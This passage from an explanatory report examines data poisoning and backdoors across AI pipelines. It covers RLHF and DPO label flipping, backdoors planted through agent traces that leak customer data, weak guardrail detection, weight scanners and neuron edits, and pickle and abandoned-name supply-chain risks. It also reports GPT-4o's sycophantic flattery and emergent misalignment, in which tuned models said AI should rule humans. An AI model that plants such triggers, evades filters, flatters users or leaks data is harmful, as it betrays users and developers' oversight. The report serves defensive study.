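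The chat model trained on these rewards was much harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr had it answer 224 test prompts with and without the secret word and scored the answers with a clean reward model. At both model sizes, the backdoor emerged only when about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, were poisoned. Poisoning 3% was enough if training went through the prompts twice, or if all the poisoned comparisons concerned a single topic, murder. The single-topic backdoor worked poorly on other harmful topics.

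One likely reason for this resistance is that the attacker no longer chooses between answers in the last stage. The language model has to produce a harmful answer before the corrupted reward model can reward it, and a model tuned to be harmless seldom does. Another reason, Rando and Tramèr suspect, is that RLHF has to cope with frequent disagreement among honest raters and so tolerates some hostile ones. Once the backdoor took hold, though, the secret word worked even on prompts and topics that the model had not seen in training. It did not do so in models tuned only on the poisoned answers.

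Rando and Tramèr used one size of dataset, so the number of poisoned examples and their share rose together, and their results can't separate the two. The 5% figure therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number matters more than the share. The difference matters a lot in practice because a single rater could produce 2,100 bad comparisons but could hardly supply 5% of a very large dataset.

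The experiment also assumes that the developer reuses the same prompts in both stages, does not check for hostile ratings, and has the same person write each prompt and judge the answers. Anthropic had collected the data this way because it got good results with a single rater per prompt.

### Choosing which ratings to flip

Rando and Tramèr mostly poisoned comparisons at random. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) examines how much an attacker gains by choosing them carefully. It analyses direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. The paper shows that, for a simplified class of models, flipping one label changes the direction of training by a fixed amount, however far training has progressed.

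Suppose a rater chose A, and the model currently gives that choice a probability of p. Under the preference formula, the honest label pushes the gap in A's favour up with a strength of 1 − p, while a flipped label pushes it down with a strength of p. Flipping the label therefore changes the push by exactly 1, whatever the value of p. This lets an attacker with a copy of the dataset calculate before training starts which flips would move the model furthest towards a goal.

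*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a way to reduce the number of flipped labels in a poisoned dataset while still producing the same reward model. Figures from cruder attacks, such as the 5% above, may therefore overstate how much data a careful attacker needs to poison. However, simple rules for choosing which examples to poison don't seem to help much. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned the most harmful conversations first, their reward models were about the same as with random poisoning.

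An attacker who can only add comparisons may find it harder to mislead a model than one who can flip existing ones. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that misleading a model by adding data may take a large poisoned set. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) also studies added comparisons, but leaves open whether its attacks on RLHF and DPO would work beyond the simple models it assumes. Commercial language models are far more complicated, so this theory is better evidence about which kinds of access are dangerous than about how many labels an attacker would need.

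### Who can alter a training label

A rater can falsify only their own comparisons, but reviewers and database administrators at a labelling vendor can change everyone's, and an intruder in the vendor's systems might be able to as well. The data vendor Mercor has suffered a breach, so such intrusions are a realistic worry. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) considers an attack further along the chain, in which a training platform picks out the comparisons on a chosen topic and swaps the preferred and rejected answers. A developer that collected only honest ratings may then still end up with a poisoned reward model.

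Duplicate rating is a common check. Suppose that 5% of raters are hostile and recognise one another's secret word, and that the vendor sends every comparison to three randomly chosen raters and keeps the majority's choice. Hostile raters then form a majority in about 0.7% of cases. This is far below the 5% that corrupted the chat model in the 2023 experiment, but still above the 0.5% that distorted the reward model. Hostile raters will also win some votes when an honest rater happens to agree with them. Rando and Tramèr mention the simpler precaution of having one person write the prompt and another judge the answers.

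These checks are weaker than they look because honest raters often disagree. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* lists simple errors and too little expert involvement among the sources of noise in ratings. A vendor that dismissed everyone who was regularly outvoted would lose many honest workers. The developer also can't simply delete harmful prompts, because raters are supposed to write them so that the model learns to refuse. The paper instead proposes changing the training method so that a limited number of flipped labels can't change the model much.

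Duplicate rating does not protect against a platform that swaps the labels after the vote. Our retailer could catch this by keeping its own copy of the ratings and comparing it with the version used in training, if the platform lets it see that version.

Some developers use a language model as the rater, which is cheaper than paying people. Three copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so asking all three adds little. The rater is also exposed to prompt injection in the answers it reads. The 2023 experiment gives some idea of how a rater's errors spread, because a reward model is also a model used as a rater. A few hundred bad human labels corrupted the reward model, which then scored every answer in the final stage, but the chat model remained harmless at that level of poisoning.

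### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ratings can also make a model behave worse when nobody is attacking it. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

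OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's account does not give the weights of the signals, but invented numbers can show their effect. Suppose a frank answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings count for 10% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 0.92 to 0.63. If they count for half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.60, and the model learns to flatter even if every rating is sincere.

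OpenAI calls this an early assessment and does not blame the ratings alone. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. In some cases memory made the sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

OpenAI's standard evaluations before the release looked good, but none of those it required for a launch measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but the trial was a poor check on the new signal because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

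OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had seen that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. The new prompt could only soften a tendency that was in the weights. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A retailer could repeat this mistake on a smaller scale. If it tunes its returns agent on customers' ratings, refusals will probably get worse ratings than refunds, even when they follow the returns policy. Duplicate rating would not help, because most customers would agree. Rando and Tramèr had warned in 2023 that developers who automatically learn from chat users' feedback train on ratings from millions of people they have no reason to trust. An organised group could deliberately use its ratings to skew the model.

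### From a sensitivity label to an answer

Sensitivity labels take effect after training, when the agent looks for text to answer a question. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on a company's emails and documents, is a well-documented example. Suppose a manager labels a plan for job cuts "Confidential", and an employee later asks Copilot about the company's plans for next year.

Copilot searches with that employee's own permissions, so it can use the file only if the employee could have opened it anyway. Microsoft's documentation describes a further filter, a data loss prevention (DLP) policy, which is a set of rules that an administrator writes. One such rule can exclude every item with a "Confidential" label. If the label also encrypts the file, the employee needs two rights that Microsoft calls VIEW and EXTRACT, the second of which is the right to copy text. Put as a condition,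 Copilot may use an item if

the user may open it AND no rule blocks its label AND (it is not encrypted OR the user may copy its text)

If the answer is no, the contents should never reach the model, and a prompt injection can't change that.

The filter hides an item's contents but not necessarily its existence. A blocked file can still appear among the sources of an answer, and its name alone may reveal something sensitive, such as planned job cuts. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office365ITPros, 2026) describes a test using a confidential email about an invented project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference to the project but could not disclose what it said.

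### The Copilot fault of early 2026

Office365ITPros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat* (2025) described the label rule for Copilot as a preview in March 2025, with general release planned for that June. Customers first reported on 21 January 2026 that Copilot Chat was summarising emails that the rule should have blocked. In a service advisory of 3 February, which Office365ITPros quotes, Microsoft attributed this to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not appear to be affected. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February. John's *Fortune* article *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (2026) also reports that Microsoft acknowledged a code error that February and said it had addressed it.

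The software failed to apply the administrators' rules in two folders, even though the rules and the email labels were correct and nobody had attacked the system. Office365ITPros points out that Sent Items is an obvious place to test such a rule, because confidential messages routinely end up there.

Copilot was summarising users' own sent messages and drafts for those same users, so the fault was less serious than headlines about leaked emails suggested. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports a Microsoft spokesperson as saying that nobody had gained access to information they were not already allowed to see. Still, a company may have good reasons to keep certain text away from an AI system, no matter who asks for it. A summary can also reach people who never received the email, for example if the user pastes it into an unlabelled document.

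Encryption would have added little protection here. The person who encrypts an item always keeps the right to copy its text, so Copilot can always return that text to them, according to Microsoft's documentation. Only the filter's label rule could have blocked an email that the user had written and encrypted.

The amount of confidential text Copilot processed is hard to estimate. According to TechInformed, a technology news site, public copies of Microsoft's incident notices don't include the date the defect was introduced, the number of organisations affected or the number of emails involved. Office365ITPros asked whether the fault had existed from the start or came with a later change. The answer would have shown whether the rule had ever worked properly in those folders.

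### Missing, wrong and ignored labels

A rule that looks for labels has no effect on a document without one. A document may lack a label because nobody applied one or because software did not pass it on. According to Microsoft's documentation, a label on a whole SharePoint site or Teams group does not carry over to the items inside it. An administrator who marks a team's workspace "Confidential" may wrongly assume that its files have the same label. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) describes a planned Microsoft control, expected in January 2027, that would keep unlabelled items already classified as sensitive out of answers from Cowork, one of Microsoft's AI products. This control would rely on a classifier, which can also be wrong, instead of on the author to label the item.

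A wrong label can be too permissive or too restrictive. If someone marks a fraud investigator's notes as "Public", the returns agent may quote them to the customer under investigation. If someone marks the returns policy "Highly Confidential", whether by mistake or as a deliberate attack, the agent loses access to the policy and may answer without it. Copilot guards against one kind of overly permissive label. When it writes new text from a labelled source, the text inherits the source's label if that label ranks higher than the existing one, even if a person chose the existing one by hand.

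Ignored labels are harder to notice because the document looks protected. The Copilot fault was an accident, but Microsoft also documents permanent gaps. The label rule does not cover emails sent before 2025, calendar invitations or files that users upload directly into a prompt. Copilot also does not recognise labels on Teams chats or on data that arrives from outside systems through plugins. The rule does not apply to Channel Agent, a separate assistant for group conversations in Teams. Channel Agent checks whether the person asking may copy the text but not whether others in the channel may open the file, so its answer can reveal the contents to them.

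Even perfect labels would not fix overly broad permissions. John reports that many employees can open far more than anyone intended, through public links, sites shared with the whole company and group memberships that nobody has reviewed in years. Employees used to come across little of this material because searching for it took effort. An agent removes that effort, and the security company Zenity told John that it had seen many cases of agents revealing information to employees who should not have had access to it. Zenity sells products that monitor agents, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

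Companies can choose a stricter label setting that stops Office programs from sending a document's contents to connected services, including Copilot. Office365ITPros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026) reports that Microsoft extended the setting to cover every such service. As a result, it also turns off suggested replies, text predictions and some of the checks that warn Outlook users about possible leaks.

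### Who may change a sensitivity label

A document's author usually picks its label, though software can also apply one automatically. Microsoft requires the EXPORT or full control usage right to change the label on an encrypted item. If the file is not encrypted, anyone who can edit it can normally relabel it. An attacker who takes over an ordinary employee's account could therefore lower the labels on many documents, one by one, leaving a trail of changes.

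Changing the rule is quicker and affects every document. Microsoft's documentation lists nine roles and groups whose members can edit the policy for Copilot, from general administrators to specialists in compliance and AI. If a member removes "Confidential" from the list of blocked labels, every file keeps its label, which still looks correct to anyone who opens the file. The change or its reversal can take up to four hours to reach Copilot.

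## Model tuning: backdoors planted through an agent's training traces

Tuning an agent takes thousands of traces, and paying people to do that many tasks is expensive. Developers increasingly have a large model, the teacher, do the tasks, then train a smaller and cheaper model, the student, to copy its steps. Trace collection often runs without human supervision. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested how an attacker could use this process to plant a backdoor. Nearly all of the researchers worked at ServiceNow, which sells agents to businesses.

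They considered an attacker who supplies traces, one who publishes a base model, and one who controls a web page or tool that the teacher uses. In almost all their experiments, the attacker wants the finished agent to send a user's private details to an outside server.

### The backdoored policy

An agent's policy, written π, is the rule by which it chooses its next action. The policy takes an observation o, such as a customer's message or the result of a tool call, and gives each possible action a probability. The model's weights determine these probabilities. The attacker wants the tuned weights to produce a policy with two branches:

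π(o) = π_malicious(o) if o contains the trigger t

π(o) = π_normal(o) if it does not

A trace is a series of pairs (o₁, a₁), (o₂, a₂), ..., each containing an observation and the action that followed it. Tuning makes each recorded action more likely after its observation. The attacker therefore needs some pairs in which the observation contains the trigger t and the action is malicious. The rest of the trace can be genuine.

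Boisvert and colleagues measured the share of tasks in which the agent sent data to the attacker's address (the attack success rate) and the share of tasks it completed. A backdoor is hard to notice if both are high.

The experiments used two benchmarks. τ-bench, the simulated shop on which the returns agent is modelled, has 115 test tasks. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks for an agent that operates a web browser. The shop agents were Qwen 2.5 models from Alibaba, mostly with 3 or 7 billion parameters. The web agents were the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

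### Poisoned traces

To get clean traces for the shop, the researchers had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model attempt 500 training tasks ten times each, with GPT-4o playing the customers. They kept the roughly 4,000 successful attempts. In the poisoned traces, the trigger is an extra passage in a customer record, worded like an ordinary privacy notice. In its next step, the agent sends the customer's details to an outside server. It then completes the request, so the customer sees nothing unusual.

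The web data came from an existing collection of about 45,000 single steps. The researchers copied some of these steps, added a hidden page element containing the trigger, and replaced the recorded action with a call that leaked the user's goal.

| Agent | Poisoned examples | Share of the data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| Shop | 80 | 2% | 1.02% |
| Shop | 100 | 2.5% | 97.13% |
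| Shop | 200 | 5% | 99.68% |
| Web | 225 | 0.5% | above 0% |
| Web | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |

In the shop, 20 more poisoned traces raised the attack's success rate from near zero to nearly 100%. The exact threshold probably matters little. The paper's error margins match repeated attempts at the same tasks rather than repeated training, so the jump might come at a different number of traces in another training run. The threshold also depends on the model. With 200 poisoned traces, the attack succeeded in 47% of tasks for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and in about 99.7% for the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions.

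According to the paper's ethics statement, poisoning as little as 2% of the data gives an attack success rate of over 80%. Sanna (2025) repeats the figure in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*. It holds for the web agent, for which poisoning 1% was enough, but in the shopping task the attack succeeded only about 1% of the time with 2% of the data poisoned.

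Boisvert and colleagues say that the poisoned agents did their normal work as well as clean ones, but their results show a small gap. The 7-billion-parameter model completed 22.6% of shop tasks before tuning, 41.7% after tuning on clean traces and 35.4% after tuning on data with 5% poison. The difference of about six points between the tuned models could be chance, or the backdoor could have made the agent slightly worse at its normal work. A retailer would probably not notice the gap, because it would have no cleanly tuned version for comparison and would see only that the tuned agent did much better than the untuned one.

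The backdoor also carried over to a different job. When the researchers moved the 7-billion-parameter shop agent trained on 5% poisoned data to airline tasks, it leaked data in 82% of them, compared with 1% for the smaller model.

The trigger's wording made a large difference, as it had when Hu and colleagues poisoned pretraining data. On the web benchmark with 5% poisoned data, a trigger of about 100 tokens in ordinary prose worked in 98.2% of tasks, while a string of random-looking identifiers of the same length worked in 8.4%. Raising the poisoned share to 25% increased the random string's success rate to 59%, but the agent then completed about half as many tasks. An attacker therefore has good reason to choose a trigger that looks like normal text, which a person checking the traces is also least likely to question.

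### A poisoned base model

An attacker who publishes a model can poison as much of its training data as they like. Boisvert and colleagues simulated this case by taking a shop model tuned on 50% poisoned data and a web model tuned on 25%, then tuning both again on clean data, as an unsuspecting buyer would.

After the buyer trained the shop model on 70 airline traces and between 930 and 4,930 general examples of tool use, the attack still succeeded in over 90% of tasks. In the web test, the attack succeeded every time, even though the clean data came from the same collection that the researchers had earlier poisoned. Such data ought to give the model a good chance to relearn normal behaviour in familiar situations.

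The web result is the stronger evidence because the clean tuning used the same learning rate as the training that planted the backdoor. In the shop test, clean tuning of all the weights used only a tenth of the original rate, so it changed the weights in smaller steps. A variant that trained only a small adapter at the original rate also left the backdoor fully working, but an adapter changes less of the model.

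The backdoor probably survived training on clean data because, as in the pretraining experiments, that data never contained the trigger. However, these models had first been trained on far more poisoned traces than the 100 that were enough to plant a backdoor, and one planted with fewer traces might be easier to remove.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang et al., 2026) examines whether a defender can remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. A summary on Daniel Vaughan's blog counts 115 experiments and calls the results encouraging but incomplete.

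### A poisoned environment

An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor without supplying any traces or weights. A teacher agent that browses the web or calls outside tools reads text that other people control, and if it follows a prompt injection in that text, the resulting trace becomes a training example for the student model.

In the notation above, the attacker turns an ordinary observation o into (o, t, j), where t is the trigger and j is an injection that makes the teacher take the malicious action. The developer's own collection process then produces the poisoned pair. Unlike an ordinary injection, this one can affect every agent trained on the trace, as well as the agent that reads it.

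For the shop, the researchers put the injection in the output of a tool that supposedly logged compliance checks. The injection appeared in 200 of about 4,000 traces. For the web, they hid it in pages visited by hundreds of exploring agents based on Llama 3.1 70B. A second copy of that model described what each agent seemed to be trying to do, and a third kept only the traces that made sense as attempts at that goal. Even after this filtering, the dataset of about 54,000 examples contained 1,242 poisoned ones.

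After tuning on this data, the shop agent leaked data in 100% of tasks and the web agent in 91.65%. However, the researchers used the whole injection as the trigger in these tests, and even the untuned student models obeyed it in 17% of shop tasks and 41% of web tasks.

Tuning therefore made an existing weakness much worse. How much of the increase came from the poison is unclear, because the researchers compared the poisoned students with untuned ones rather than with students tuned on clean traces. The untuned Llama model completed only 0.6% of web tasks, and it may sometimes have failed to leak data because it could not use its tools properly. Clean tuning would have improved that skill too.

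The attacker's text must also appear twice, once while the teacher collects traces and again when the deployed agent runs. That is plausible for text on a popular website or in a shared tool. For the returns agent, a seller's product description could appear both times if the retailer collected its traces in the live shop. The teacher must also follow the injected instructions, so a teacher that resists them better would produce fewer poisoned traces.

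### Why reinforcement learning left the backdoor in place

Many developers follow tuning on traces with reinforcement learning. Boisvert and colleagues tried this on the shop agent with 5% poison, using a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The agent attempts each task several times, and a program gives every attempt a reward, in this case 1 for completing the task and 0 for failing. The method then calculates

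advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes the steps of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose two of four attempts to process a customer's return succeed. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the successful attempts get an advantage of +1 and the failed ones get −1. If one of the successful attempts also sent the customer's address to a stranger, it still gets +1, and training makes all its steps more likely, including the leak.

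In the experiment, the agent practised on 200 clean tasks. Over three passes, its task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the attack success rate barely changed, going from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared during practice, so there were no leaks for the method to penalise.

This shows that rewarding task completion can leave a dormant backdoor undisturbed. Boisvert and colleagues also suspect that such rewards could strengthen a backdoor, which follows from the formula if the trigger appears in practice, but they did not test that case. They suggest that future work try rewarding individual steps. These rewards could penalise the leak in the example above, but they would not help on tasks without the trigger, because the agent takes no malicious step there.

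### What the filters caught

A developer can screen traces before tuning. Boisvert and colleagues tried this with four guardrail models, language models trained to recognise harmful content. Each cell in the table gives the true positive rate (the share of malicious examples flagged) and then the false positive rate (the share of clean examples flagged by mistake).

| Guardrail | Poisoned traces, web | Poisoned traces, shop | Poisoned environment, web | Poisoned environment, shop |
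|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.11% / 0.06% | 0.0% / 0.9% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.19% / 0.62% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0.0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.99% / 0.80% | 0.0% / 0.2% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.46% / 9.32% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

A guardrail that flags clean and malicious data equally often is no better than deleting traces at random. GPT-OSS-Safeguard did worse than random deletion in the shop. It reacted to the addresses and card numbers that customer service involves, and it often flagged the customer's message while missing the tool result that contained the attack.

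The only useful result came from AprielGuard on the web data from the poisoned environment. Boisvert and colleagues calculate that 372 of the 1,242 poisoned examples would remain after filtering. That matches a detection rate of 70%, while the 69.3% in their results would leave about 381. Both numbers exceed 225, the smallest number that had any effect in the test with poisoned web traces. But 225 examples only brought the success rate above zero, and the next number with a reported rate is 454. The remaining examples might therefore cause anything from rare to reliable leaks.

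The calculation also assumes that the developer deletes the flagged examples without investigating further. AprielGuard would have flagged about 860 examples with no false alarms, from which an attentive developer would realize that someone had attacked the collection. Since the injections shared the same wording, the developer could then have found the rest with a text search. An attacker could make this harder by varying the wording.

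For the shop data, GPT-OSS-Safeguard would miss 158 of the 200 poisoned traces, well above the 100 that gave 97% success in the direct attack. If its false positive rate applies to whole traces, it would also remove about half of the 3,800 clean ones. Poisoned traces would then rise from 5% of the data to nearly 8%.

Boisvert and colleagues tested only general-purpose filters for finding poisoned steps. A simple search for calls to outside services might have done better. The researchers had added the ability to make these calls to the web agent, so the original clean steps probably contained none, and the search would have found the directly poisoned steps. A real dataset may contain many legitimate calls, but a retailer could still list every outside address in its traces and ask about the ones it does not recognise.

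Guardrails that monitored the running agent did little better. With either LlamaFirewall or Granite Guardian, the shop agent from the poisoned environment still leaked data in every task. The web agent leaked data in 84.55% of tasks with LlamaFirewall and 92.73% with Granite Guardian, compared with 91.65% with neither. These tools evaluate each observation or action mostly in isolation, and sending a customer's details to another system can be a normal part of business.

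For the poisoned base models, the researchers tried Watch the Weights. This method subtracts the base model's weights from the tuned model's and extracts the main directions in which tuning moved them. It then flags any task that activates those directions unusually strongly compared with a set of normal examples. It caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless shop tasks and all harmless web tasks. In the shop, the normal examples were mainly general tool use, so ordinary airline requests looked unusual. A better set of examples might help, but a buyer who does not know the trigger would struggle to tell whether the set was good enough.

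### What the attacker needs

The attacker must know the format in which the agent writes its actions, because a malformed tool call does nothing. Popular frameworks publish their formats, so this is easy to learn, but the format still matters in testing. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, counts how often a model writes the attacker's command, whether or not the command works.

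To leak data, the agent must also have a way to send it out. If a retailer lets the returns agent contact only the retailer's own systems and the payment provider, the leak in these experiments fails. Blocking ordinary web requests may not be enough, since *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes a model that leaks data through DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses. Boisvert and colleagues argue that an attacker could instead choose an action within the agent's normal powers, such as deleting records. Issuing an improper refund would be another such action, because the returns agent needs its refund tool to do its job.

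Their only test of a different action suggests that some actions are easier to hide than others. They trained the web agent to go to the attacker's website when it saw the trigger. It did so in 69% of tasks but completed only 5% of them, because going to the website interrupted its work. A developer would be more likely to investigate that than a quiet data transfer followed by a successful return to the task.

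The largest model in these experiments had 32 billion parameters and completed only about half of the shop tasks. Commercial agents often use much larger and more capable models. Size alone is unlikely to protect them, since the attack did not weaken between 7 and 32 billion parameters, but these results don't show how many traces it would take to backdoor a leading model.

Coding agents are a more obvious target because they are built to run commands. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft's security researchers, discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead such agents to run an attacker's code. Boisvert and colleagues tested the same two routes with direct poisoning and base models. With a coding agent, the attacker needs no special tool for sending data, since a command that downloads and runs a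 program can do that and much else.

### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

Checks on model files mostly look for malicious code that runs when someone loads the model. *Model-as-a-Trojan* argues that no file scanner can find a backdoor in the weights, because a conditional behaviour looks like any other ability until the trigger appears. Microsoft research published in February 2026 suggests that scanners can find at least some of these backdoors.

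Microsoft found three signs that a model has a backdoor. One is that the model pays attention to the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much more predictable. Entropy measures this predictability. If the possible next tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 2 bits, and a single certain token has an entropy of 0. A request for a poem normally allows many openings, but a trigger that always produces the same sentence brings the entropy close to zero.

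Another sign is that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples especially well. When Microsoft's researchers prompted a model with the special markers that structure its chats, it often produced fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. The last sign is that approximate triggers often work too. In some models, a single token from the original trigger was enough. Real models therefore only approximate the clean division in the formula for the backdoored policy, which gives a defender more ways to find the trigger.

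Microsoft's scanner extracts memorised text from a model, picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by how strongly they produce these signs. It needs no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour, and it does not train the model further. Microsoft tested it on open models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Some were clean, and others had backdoors that the researchers had planted, in some cases by training small adapters. The company says the scanner was effective and raised few false alarms, but it gives no rates in its announcement.

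The scanner needs the model's files, so a retailer that rents a model over the internet cannot use it. It works best when the trigger leads to a fixed output. The outputs of the backdoors in *Malice in Agentland* are only partly fixed, because the tool and the address stay the same while the customer's details change. Their triggers are also passages of ordinary prose, which may be harder to pick out than an odd string. Microsoft's announcement does not report a test on agents like these, so the scanner is promising but unproven against Boisvert and colleagues' attack.

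An attacker who can edit a model's files may not need any training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) presents Lazarus, a technique that plants a backdoor by changing fewer than ten neurons. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), these neurons rarely become active. The researchers reprogrammed them to detect a trigger, such as a change of date, and make the agent output the attacker's command. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

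Advanced AI agents could spot the edits when the researchers asked them to look, but reliable detection requires comparing the weights with the originals. Lazarus stands out in this comparison because it changes a few weights a lot, while normal tuning changes many weights a little. Tuning on poisoned traces also spreads its changes across many weights, so the comparison would probably miss a backdoor planted that way. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam objects that Microsoft gives no detection rates, false positive rates or costs for using agents as auditors. He adds that catching experimental edits does not show that the method would catch an attacker who designed edits to evade it.

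A defender without the weights can still monitor what an agent does. Sanna trained classifiers on 51 features of agents' traces, such as the time between steps and the number of files read. The classifiers were 92.7% accurate on traces from the model used in training but 49.2% accurate on traces from other models, which is no better than guessing because half the dataset was clean. Telling the classifier which model produced each trace raised its accuracy across all six models to 90.6%.

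That is weak evidence about backdoors in weights, because Sanna imitated them by putting malicious examples in the prompt or altering the agent's tools, and kept only traces that differed measurably from normal ones. The leak in *Malice in Agentland* adds a single tool call to an otherwise normal return, so it might stand out much less.

### Tuning data that looks harmless

Tuning can also change a model's behaviour far beyond the task it covers, without any trigger. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The tuned model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Some of these answers said that AI should rule over humans.

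When the researchers changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, tuning on the same code did not have this effect. The model apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people bad code, and applied it to other tasks. If so, a retailer that tunes its returns agent on conversations in which staff mislead customers about their rights could get an agent that is stingy with returns and also behaves badly in unrelated tasks.

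This kind of change seems easier to reverse than a backdoor. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore a model's normal behaviour. The company preferences in Graf and colleagues' study also mostly faded with clean tuning. But Betley and colleagues also made a version that misbehaved only when a trigger was present.

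Tuning data can pass on a model's traits even when a reader would find nothing objectionable in it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a fondness for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything but the numbers, then tuned a copy of the original model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. Misaligned teachers passed on some of their misalignment in the same way, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations.

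The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. It therefore probably played little part in *Malice in Agentland*, where the teachers were much larger models than the students. It matters more for a retailer that tunes a fresh copy of its model each year on traces from last year's agent. If last year's agent had picked up a bad tendency, the new one might inherit it from traces of correctly handled returns, and reading or filtering those traces would not reveal the problem.

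## Downloaded models and software: Hugging Face, LiteLLM and Microsoft's Agent Framework

A backdoor in a model's weights changes only what the model writes. The weights file and the software around it can do more, because downloaded code runs with the permissions of the program that loads it. Malicious code in the returns agent could use the payment provider's key without involving the model.

### What happens when a model file loads

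Hugging Face runs a website where companies and individuals share models and datasets. Many of the older models there use pickle, Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. One instruction might create an empty table, another might fill it with numbers, and another might call a function that turns the table into a layer of the model. The format needs function calls because a Python object can be almost anything, but the standard loader does not restrict which functions a file may call, so a malicious file can call one that runs commands on the computer loading it. The commands run during loading, before the model produces any output, and the file can still produce a working model afterwards.

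Hugging Face's own format, safetensors, contains no instructions. The file begins with a header that lists the name, number type, dimensions and position of each block of weights, and the rest is numbers. A block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights at two bytes each takes up 33,554,432 bytes, so the loader copies that many bytes into memory and goes on to the next block. If someone hides a program among the weights, the loader copies it as numbers and never runs it. Recent versions of PyTorch, a widely used library for running models, make pickle safer by limiting it, by default, to calling functions on an approved list.

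A safe format only stops the weights file from running code when it loads. Some models come with their own Python code because the standard libraries don't support their design, and a user who allows that code to run lets its author do anything a malicious pickle file could. The format also doesn't protect against a backdoor trained into the weights, which load normally.

### Reusing an abandoned name

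A model's address on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name, and software usually requests the address rather than a particular file. If the owner deletes the account and someone else registers its name, that person can create a model with the same name as the old one. The retailer's software will then download the new model the next time it fetches a copy, even though the retailer has changed nothing. Moving a model to a new account can create the same problem. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address, so the retailer has no reason to update its software, but the redirect works only until someone claims the old name.

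In 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that this problem also affected the model catalogues of Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Some listed models came from accounts that no longer existed.

Safetensors would not help, because the newcomer can supply a backdoored model in a safe format. Requesting a specific commit, which is a saved state of a repository identified by a fingerprint, does help. A new repository under the old name will not contain that commit, so the download fails. The retailer can avoid this interruption by keeping its own copy of the model.

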